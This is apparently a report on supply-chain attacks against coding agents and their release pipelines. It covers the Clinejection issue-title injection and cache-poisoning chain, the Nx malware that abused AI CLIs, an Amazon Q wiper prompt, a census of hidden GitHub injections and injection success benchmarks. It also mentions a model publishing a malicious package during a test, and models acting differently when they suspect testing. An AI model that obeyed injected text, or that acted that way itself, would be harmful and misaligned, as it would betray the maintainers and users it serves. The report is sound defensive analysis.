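#### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Checking the publisher's name didn't help because attackers had tampered with a genuine product. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, says this may have affected up to 5,000 users. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the code collected information about the developer's machine and tried to open a connection that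 would let an attacker control it.

This too was ordinary malware, as was the tampered release of Cline in February 2026. Uninstalling the extension may not be enough, because the malware tried to leave a way back in. Thoughtworks advises teams to prepare to wipe affected machines, revoke exposed credentials and check the repositories those credentials could access.

### Controls and their costs

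Each of these controls stops some bad installs and makes some legitimate work harder.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file | A package changing unexpectedly between installations | A bad package that the agent adds, since adding it also updates the lock file | Old vulnerabilities stay until someone updates the file |
| Allowlist of packages and registries | Invented names, lookalikes and untrusted sources | An approved package that an attacker takes over | Someone has to approve every new package and everything it depends on |
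| Waiting period for new releases | Malware that someone discovers during the wait | Malware that stays hidden for longer | Security fixes arrive late unless someone makes an exception |
| Disabled install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the project uses the package | Packages that need to compile or download parts stop working |
| Verified hash | Code that someone swaps after the review | Code that was already malicious when reviewed | Every update needs another review and a new hash |

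A waiting period could have prevented exposure to the malicious Claude Code extension, which was available for less than a day. It would also have helped in an incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test that was wrongly connected to the internet. Trent reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A wait of a few days would have made no difference with the TrojanPony skills, however, because they were online for about four months before AIR described them.

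Waiting to install new releases conflicts with always using the latest version. YUL would reject last week's version of a package if a newer one had been published an hour ago, even if the newer one contained malware. Sharma and colleagues object that delaying updates gives attackers more time to exploit known vulnerabilities. A project can combine the two policies by choosing the newest release that is at least a few days old. Thoughtworks recommends a short review window with a fast track for urgent, verified security patches. Someone then has to decide which patches are urgent, and attackers have a reason to disguise malware as an urgent patch.

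An allowlist also needs review after the first approval, because someone else can gain control of an approved package. Adebayo reports that more than 1,500 npm packages were exposed to such a takeover until October 2026. npm's system for publishing directly from GitHub identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent identifier, so anyone who gained control of the name could publish as the project.

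The harness or the network has to enforce these controls, since an agent that can edit the allowlist can approve its own choice. Bagmar and Saraf tested a hook that checks Python install commands before they run, and it blocked 10 of their 11 attacks. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hook doesn't check packages the agent writes straight into a manifest. A company can cover both install commands and manifest edits by sending all downloads through its own registry, but someone has to run that registry.

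An allowlist would take little work for the date library, because a small library needs few packages and two maintainers can review each addition. A large web application may depend on hundreds of packages, and its developers would soon be approving names they hadn't examined. Disabling install scripts is also easy for the date library if none of its packages needs them. But the coding agent runs the tests soon after it adds a package, and the tests load the package's code. If the time-zone package is malicious, that code could still access the publishing key when the tests run.

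## From one misled run to a compromised release

Deleting the publishing key from the coding agent's workflow would keep the key away from a malicious time-zone package. The date library's releases could still be at risk, because an agent can sometimes reach another job's key. The coding tool Cline had a triage agent that held no publishing key and couldn't push code. Someone still published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm in February 2026, and the attack most likely began with the title of an issue.

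### An issue title that reached a shell

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and named it Clinejection. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that Cline's maintainers added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt. Claude could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

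The maintainers had restricted the agent's credentials. Its repository token could read the code and write to issues, according to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The only other secret in the workflow was the key for the model.

Khan tested the attack on his own copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and instructed Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address named Cline's repository but led to a commit in a fork, whose contents an attacker controls. Claude installed the package in every test, and the package's install script ran before the model could inspect it. Rizwan concludes that allowing a model with shell access to process strangers' text in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

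At this point, an attacker would have a temporary machine, a model key and the ability to edit issues. To publish a release, the attacker would still have to get from the triage workflow to one that held publishing tokens.

### How a cache connected two workflows

A build cache stores files from one workflow run so that later runs don't have to download or rebuild them. Each entry is labeled with a key. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version of the product, kept its installed dependencies in the cache. It calculated the key from the runner's operating system and a fingerprint of the lock file. Because the lock file was public, an outsider could calculate the same key. A matching key indicated which dependencies an entry was supposed to contain, but didn't prove that the entry contained them.

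In cache poisoning, an attacker saves harmful files under a key that another workflow expects. GitHub lets any workflow on the default branch read and write that branch's cache, even if the workflow file never mentions caching. Willison (2026) writes that Cline's triage and release workflows used the same cache key, but by Khan's account the triage workflow didn't need a cache step for the attack to work. Maintainers who search their workflow files for cache steps can therefore miss a workflow that can poison the cache.

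GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing entry, and deleting one requires a permission that Cline's triage agent lacked. An attacker could get around this in four steps:

1. Code running in the triage workflow fills the cache with junk until it exceeds GitHub's limit of 10 GB.
2. GitHub removes the least recently used entries to make room, including those that the release workflow needs.
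3. The attacker saves new entries under the vacant keys.
4. The nightly release workflow restores a poisoned entry, which alters the checkout step on its runner. The attacker's code then runs during that step's clean-up, in a job that has the publishing tokens.

The permission check controlled who could delete a cache entry, but anyone able to fill the cache could make GitHub delete it for them. This had recently become easier. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub enforced the cache's size limit only about once a day, according to Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. An attacker had to exploit the first weakness several times, and each attempt increased the chance that someone would notice. After GitHub began enforcing the limit more often, an attacker needed only one run.

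Cline's production release workflow didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve its runs. Neither precaution protected production releases, because someone who stole a nightly token could publish a production release without running that workflow. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both the nightly and production versions. On npm, both versions of its command-line program were the same package.

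### Twenty days from the planted issue to the release

Khan reported the weakness privately to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had apparently used the same method. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it in Cline's real repository 12 days before Khan's disclosure, with a title much like the ones Khan had tested. Khan's copy of the repository had been public, so Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there.

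| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues appear in his public copy |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens the planted issue in Cline's repository and closes it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in an unusual way |
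| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflows and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working publishing credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm with an old token |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 UTC | Cline publishes version 2.4.0 and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

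Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works before treating it as revoked.

The vulnerable workflow was in place for 50 days, and the unauthorised package was available for about eight hours. According to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated builds also download packages.

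Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions.

Cline calls the effect on users low, while Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

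### What is confirmed and what is inferred

The evidence is strongest for the start and end of the chain. The archive shows the planted issue, and Cline confirms that someone used a compromised npm token. The evidence for the middle is circumstantial. The script that the planted package fetched is gone, so its contents are unknown. The failures in the nightly workflow match a known side effect of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released, but Khan says it's unclear whether the attacker got in through the triage workflow. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

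| Link | Evidence | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A planted title reaches the triage agent | Confirmed by the archived issue and Cline's description of the workflow | Let only trusted users' issues start the agent |
| Claude runs the stranger's package | Inferred from Khan's tests; no public log of the real run | Give the triage agent no shell |
| The attacker poisons the cache | Inferred from the failures in the nightly workflow | Don't restore caches in release workflows |
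| The attacker steals a publishing token | Cline confirms the compromise; the method is inferred | Keep production tokens out of the nightly workflow |
| The token still works on 17 February | Confirmed by Cline | Test the old token after revoking it |
| Users install version 2.3.0 | Confirmed by Cline; the download count is StepSecurity's | Make users' package managers wait a day before installing a new release |

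It's also unproven that the same person opened the issue, emailed Khan and published the package. Bargury thinks the account that opened the issue belonged to someone looking for bugs, partly because it had been used to test a different flaw on a New Relic repository the day before. If so, that motive may explain why the package was harmless, but this is weak evidence of who published it.

Cline has since removed its triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm token with npm's trusted publishing. Datadog Security Labs explains that the workflow now presents a temporary identity issued by GitHub, which npm checks against the publisher's settings. A thief can't use this identity weeks later, as someone did with Cline's token. But code that takes over the approved workflow while it's running could still publish, so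 keeping caches out of these workflows is still necessary.

### Nx: a release that searched developers' machines

Six months earlier, attackers had used an install script to cause the kind of harm that Cline's users escaped. On 26 August 2025, in an attack that became known as s1ngularity, they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects.

It also began with a title, this time of a pull request, but no model read it. The attackers put commands in a title that a workflow pasted into its own shell command, a known bug in conventional scripts. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, describes how the attackers got from there to the npm token:

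1. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target`, so the commands ran with the project's privileges.
2. Nx still had GitHub's old permissive token setting, so the attackers got a repository token with write access.
3. They used it to create a branch in which their own script replaced one that the release process normally ran.
4. They started the publishing workflow on that branch, which they could do because Nx allowed manual starts.
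5. Their script ran with access to the npm token and sent it to them.

The workflow that checked titles never held the npm token, but its repository token let the attackers change what the publishing workflow ran and then start that workflow. A read-only token would have stopped them at the third step. Xebia found that the vulnerable workflow was labelled as generated by Claude Code, so a coding agent may have helped to create the weakness, even though none took part in the break-in.

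The malicious packages searched developers' machines for keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. They also tried to use AI command-line tools already installed on the machines. In *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) identify the tools as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q and say the malware used them for reconnaissance and data theft.

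The malware was already running with the developer's permissions, so it could read the developer's files without an AI tool. But it could also give an AI tool a description of what to look for and have it run the search. When a developer has an agent logged in and ready to run commands, any malware running under the same account can use that agent too.

Nx says the packages were live for four hours, while Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) gives just over five. Researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. From 28 August, after npm had removed the packages, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

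Unlike the genuine Nx packages, the malicious ones had no provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a package. The missing record helped Nx detect the attack, but npm still installed packages that lacked it. Nx has since adopted trusted publishing and requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, so an attacker who took over the publishing workflow again would still need that approval.

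### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt inside the product

In Cline's case, the attacker seems to have gained access through the planted prompt. In July 2025, an attacker instead put a prompt into a release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code.

Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, automatically ran code from outsiders' pull requests on a machine that had a repository token in memory. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says in a bulletin on CodeBuild that the attacker extracted the token from memory. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to commit code to the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

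Someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted their pull request on 13 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Version 1.84.0 of the extension came out four days later. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

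AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from running, so the prompt never reached a model and nobody learned whether the agent would have obeyed it. The extension had more than 964,000 total installations, but that figure doesn't show how many people received the faulty version. AWS removed that version and released 1.85.0.

Two controls could have stopped this attack without relying on the attacker's mistake. If the stolen token had lacked write access, the attacker couldn't have used it to change the repository, and a person reviewing each release might have noticed the new code. AWS also added protection against reading the build machine's memory, but warns that a contributor's code can still use anything its build environment can access. It therefore advises against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors.

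AWS suggested, among other options, a filter that builds only trusted users' pull requests, but such filters also need checking. In January 2026, after researchers demonstrated a related weakness, AWS (2026) said it had audited its open-source repositories for misconfigured filters. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

### wfx-loot: what stolen repository tokens are worth

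The attackers of Nx and Amazon Q first had to obtain a repository token with write access. In a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, attackers started with thousands of stolen tokens of this kind rather than with prompt injection. Aikido, the company that had described the weakness in agents' workflows a year earlier, named the campaign wfx-loot.

The attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open harmless pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. That is an average of about 13 repositories per account. The pull requests tested whether each token could write to the repository. Roughly one in six went to a repository that the account's owner could change but didn't own, so a single collaborator's token could expose a careful project.

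Where the token's permissions allowed it, the attacker added a script to a workflow or the project's installation process. The script collected workflow secrets, cloud credentials and keys for AI services. The attacker then reverted the change and deleted the run's logs, often within a minute. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the script ran in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those tested. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later reported about 1,970 confirmed cases. Both counts exclude private repositories that researchers couldn't see.

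The source of most of the tokens is unknown. Cybernews reports that StepSecurity traced some to the GitHub app of the hosting company Fly.io. GitHub had issued these tokens to let the app act on behalf of its users, so anyone who stole a token could also act on a user's behalf.

A repository token was useful mainly because it led to other credentials. The script used stolen secrets to enter cloud accounts, where it created new keys and changed who could log in. Some of these changes remain after a victim replaces every stolen secret. Help Net Security also describes how the script forged passing test results to get around branch protection, a setting that blocks changes until they meet certain conditions. The forgery worked because the attacker's credentials allowed the script to write the results that the protection relied on.

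Few of the intrusions are known to have reached published packages. Automatic publishing put the script in one version of a PHP package and two versions of a Go module. In the Go module, the script was in a workflow file that doesn't run during a build. The PHP package was more dangerous, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised.

GitHub had already started to restrict this kind of attack. Since 28 July 2026 it has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, as Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports. Gheist, a similar campaign, still worked in private repositories, which the hold doesn't cover. The wfx-loot script ran in many public repositories despite the hold, and published accounts don't explain how.

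### How compromise spreads between jobs

In all these attacks, one job changed something that a more powerful job later trusted. The jobs could be in separate files and run on separate machines, and their connection was easy to miss because neither job's permissions listed it.

| Connection | What the attacker changes | What happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | An entry under an expected key | A release job restores it and runs the attacker's code | Cline, as inferred |
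| Repository token | A script on a new branch | A publishing job runs the script with its own secrets | Nx |
| Stored file | An instruction file in a shared folder | Another agent loads it as guidance | OpenAI's workflow, in Novee's demonstration |
| Automatic publishing | The project's code | The release process sends the change to users | Amazon Q, wfx-loot |

A job's own permissions therefore understate what an attacker can gain from it. A better estimate is:

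effective authority of a job = its own authority + the authority of every job it can influence, directly or through other jobs

Cline's triage agent could directly read the code, edit issues and use the model. It could also influence the nightly release workflow through the cache, and that workflow had the authority to publish Cline on three services. This is a worst case, since each step still has to work and a model may refuse to take the first one.

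To make this estimate for the date library, the maintainers would list everything the triage agent can change and find every job that uses any of it. They would then repeat the search for each of those jobs until they found no new ones. The triage agent's token can push a branch, so it can change what a release workflow runs. GitHub normally prevents a repository token from starting further workflows, but the attack on Nx used an exception for workflows that allow manual starts. If the date library's release workflow also allows manual starts, a stranger could use an issue to reach the publishing key without involving the coding agent.

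Making the triage agent's token read-only for everything except issues would close that route. It wouldn't close a route through the cache, which was open at Cline even though its triage agent had almost the same restricted permissions. If the date library's release workflow restores a cache, the maintainers also have to remove that step, even though the release will then take longer to build.

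## How often attacks occur and how often models obey

A demonstration can prove only that an attack on a coding agent works. In November 2026 Nakibly and Babo published a census of hidden text on GitHub that gives a first answer to how often outsiders try such attacks and how often models obey.

### A census of hidden text

The census covers all of the roughly 95 million public issues and pull requests created on GitHub from June to September 2026. It also covers about 48 million items going back to August 2025, including comments and reviews, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

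Nakibly and Babo searched issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden in HTML comments. They also searched for typical attack phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates they checked were false alarms. Many were ordinary English or discussions of prompt injection.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| The item contains hidden text other than known automatic markers | 4,902,477 |
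| A fast model suspects instructions to an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text doesn't come entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| A person confirms that the text addresses an AI | 2,281 |

The template check was necessary because GitHub copies a template's hidden notes into each new issue or pull request, where they look like the contributor's own words. The manual review changed the count of attacks even more. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but the reviewers accepted only 32 of these and found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category. The model's count was therefore about 24 times the reviewers' total of 43.

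### The 43 attacks

The census counts hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. By this definition, 43 of the 142.7 million items were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. All but four were in issues, usually below a believable bug report or a small correction.

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | An issue told Gemini CLI's duplicate-finding agent to put its repository token where a later step might publish it |
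| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | A feature request for a small game asked the coding agent to add a secret command that awarded the requester a million points |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A fake note told a Microsoft project's triage agent that the issue had already passed review |

In 24 of the 43 attacks, the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often a triage agent. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow files. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic.

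The average rate is therefore a poor estimate for any one project. Gemini CLI's repository received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. Judging by the issue numbers, it had at most about 7,300 new issues and pull requests in that time, so at least about one in 1,800 contained an attack. The date library would probably attract less attention from attackers, although 12 of the attacked repositories had fewer than ten stars.

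The total also depends on how attacks are counted. One account wrote 11 of the 43 attacks by filing the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that worked on it to follow the account and star its projects. Six other attacks were designed to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and criminals can use them too.

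On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text. Seven of the eight deleted ones were bait issues whose author had removed the repositories. Only one attacked project had deleted an attack itself. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the instructions months later.

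### Markers that outsiders could imitate

Attacks made up only 2% of the hidden text addressed to AI. Two thirds of it (1,519 items) was instructions from projects to their own agents. Most of the rest was restrictions on contributors' agents or instructions to an AI reviewer about how to write, such as using Japanese.

Agents that run on separate machines need somewhere to leave messages for each other, and they can all already access an issue's thread. Hidden comments let them use it without cluttering the page. In one project, before starting work on an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If another agent posted a claim first, that agent gets the job. Other hidden comments record the state of a task or mark parts of a thread for agents to skip.

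The high share is partly due to five projects, which wrote 56% of these markers. But the practice is also spreading. From June to September, the rate among new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects using such markers rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same months.

The markers are a security problem because they are plain text in a public thread. Anyone who can comment can copy one, and an agent that checks only the wording will treat the copy as genuine. In ten projects, the census found 47 markers recording that a change was approved or ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. A stranger who forged one of these might get a change accepted without the review it had supposedly passed.

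Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real marker; the fake note to Microsoft's triage agent used a format the attacker had invented. They also didn't examine whether the programs that read the markers check who posted them, so the number of projects vulnerable to a forged marker is unknown.

### What the census leaves out

The census counts only hidden text. It leaves out instructions in visible titles and descriptions, and in commit messages, source code and instruction files. The planted issue that probably led to the unauthorised Cline release wouldn't count, because its instructions were in the title. The missing attacks could include many of the most dangerous ones, because an attack doesn't need to be hidden if the agent starts automatically.

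Coverage of comments is also poor. GH Archive no longer records most GitHub activity, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues the researchers' own collection found. Manual review corrected the classifiers' false alarms but couldn't recover attacks they missed. The count of 43 attacks is therefore a minimum.

A separate search of README files in the two million most popular repositories found attacks in four, using two distinct texts. A search of 250,000 recently created repositories found none.

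### Replaying the attacks

To test whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools each model tried to use but did not run any of them.

The researchers repeated each test with the HTML comments removed. They counted a model as obeying only if it carried out the hidden instruction when the comment was present and didn't do the same thing when it was absent. This excluded harmless actions that the task itself explained.

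| Model | Obeyed, out of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with HTML comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four models obeyed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, obeyed eight (19%), one of them only in part. It followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight attacks it obeyed targeted triage agents. Projects have a reason to choose a small model for triage, because the agent runs on every new issue and a small model costs less.

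No model obeyed an attack after the HTML comments were removed, as expected, since all 43 attacks were in those comments. The result does not show how models respond to attacks in visible text.

When Sonnet or Opus refused and gave no answer, the attack failed, but the issue also got no label or review. Some of these refusals persisted after the hidden text was removed, so something in the visible text seems to have caused them. If a hidden comment on someone else's issue can also cause a refusal, a stranger could stop a project's agent from handling ordinary reports. Haiku and Sonnet often did better, completing the task and warning about the injection.

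In the replay, each model responded only once to each attack, so the researchers judged longer attacks by their first step. Their instructions to the models also only approximated those of the real projects. The results suggest that at least some of the attacks on GitHub could work against a weak enough agent, but they don't show that any attack succeeded.

### Attacks written to succeed

The people who wrote the 43 attacks may never have tested them on the models in the replay. A determined attacker can try a text, see how the model responds and revise the text to make it more effective. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes in which the AI security company Gray Swan tested this kind of attacker. Some of the paper's co-authors work for companies whose models were included, but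 participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 2.51% of attempts succeeded in coding scenarios, where the participant controlled something such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description.

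Although only a small share of attempts worked, participants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of effective attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could read the conversation, knew which action they had to cause and could retry after seeing the response. Extended reasoning might also have helped the models resist, but most ran without it.

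But the scoring also made it harder for an attack to count as successful. In more than three quarters of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. In those scenarios, an agent that stole a key and then mentioned it would count as a failure for the attacker, even though in an unattended GitHub workflow the key would be gone before anyone read the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of all attempts against it, and only about half of those also met the other criteria.

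The competition may also explain why the strong models did so well in the replay. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A strong model's resistance to attacks developed on weaker models is therefore little evidence of how it would handle attacks refined against a strong model.

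#### Vendors' own figures

Vendors report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. The results depend heavily on the test conditions. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in coding environments with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to the model. A single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 2.09% of the time with them.

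The same model looked far safer on a Gray Swan benchmark reported in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark used 1,130 attacks in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

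TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did best in those tests, but it was the only model that obeyed the attacks found on GitHub when they were replayed; Terra obeyed none. The two rankings could both be right, because the attacks, tasks and instructions all differed. A maintainer who used OpenAI's figures to choose a model for triage could therefore have picked the one that did worst against the GitHub attacks.

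| Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the 43 attacks | No | One per attack | None | 0% of attacks for four models, 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Competition, coding scenarios | Yes, after seeing each response | Repeated | None described | 2.51% of attempts, across 13 models |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Yes, automatically | One | None | 7.03% |
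| Opus 4.8, coding | Yes, automatically | One | On | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Apparently not, since the attacks came from a collection | One | None reported | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Apparently not | Up to 15 | None reported | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | Not reported | Average per attempt | Not reported | 3.77% |

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so about 2.9% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that doesn't depend on vendors' own reports. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models did nearly as well. For Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the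 figure was 94.3%. A project can greatly reduce its risk by choosing a more resistant model, but even the best models sometimes obey injected instructions.

### How models learn to resist

Vendors train models on tasks in which a file, web page or tool result contains planted instructions. They reward the model for completing the user's task without following those instructions, so it learns to give such text less authority.

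People can't write enough new attacks by hand, so vendors also automate attack writing. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which it improves by competing against models that are learning to resist it. OpenAI uses the attacks that GPT-Red finds to make its other models more robust before release.

This kind of training seems to matter more than general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

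Training works best against attacks that resemble the training examples. TechRepublic reports that when GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 Sol directly, only about one attempt in 2,000 worked, but that rate may partly reflect OpenAI's use of GPT-Red in training. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

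### Why a low rate can mislead

A test with simulated tools can miss attacks that depend on the real machine. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 variations of their attacks in three simulators and in live GitHub workflows, where 14 worked. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators at finding attacks, missed ten of the 14 (71.4%). It also predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed live.

In one missed attack, the model obeyed an instruction to read the repository token saved on disk. The simulated machine had no saved token, so the simulator recorded a failure. A simulator made the opposite error when it let through an action that a real sandbox or network rule would have blocked.

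The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 that worked. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% versus 73.9%), because most of the attacks failed live. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a security test. None of the three simulators was built to imitate GitHub's runners, and one that was might perform much better.

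Small samples cause another error. If an attack fails in all *n* independent runs, the method that Isbarov and colleagues use puts the upper end of the 95% range for its true success rate at:

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For five failed attacks in five runs, this gives an upper limit of 43.4%. For a model that obeyed none of the 43 attacks in the replay, the limit is 8.2%, or about 10% if the 11 copies of the bait issue count as one attack. The replay therefore can't distinguish a model that never obeys such attacks from one that obeys one in twenty.

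A larger sample narrows this range only for attacks like the ones in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a different attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

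Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Repeated attempts

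A stranger can usually open more than one issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

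Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for very strong attacks on that model, which VentureBeat says came from coding environments. The formula overestimates how quickly the risk grows:

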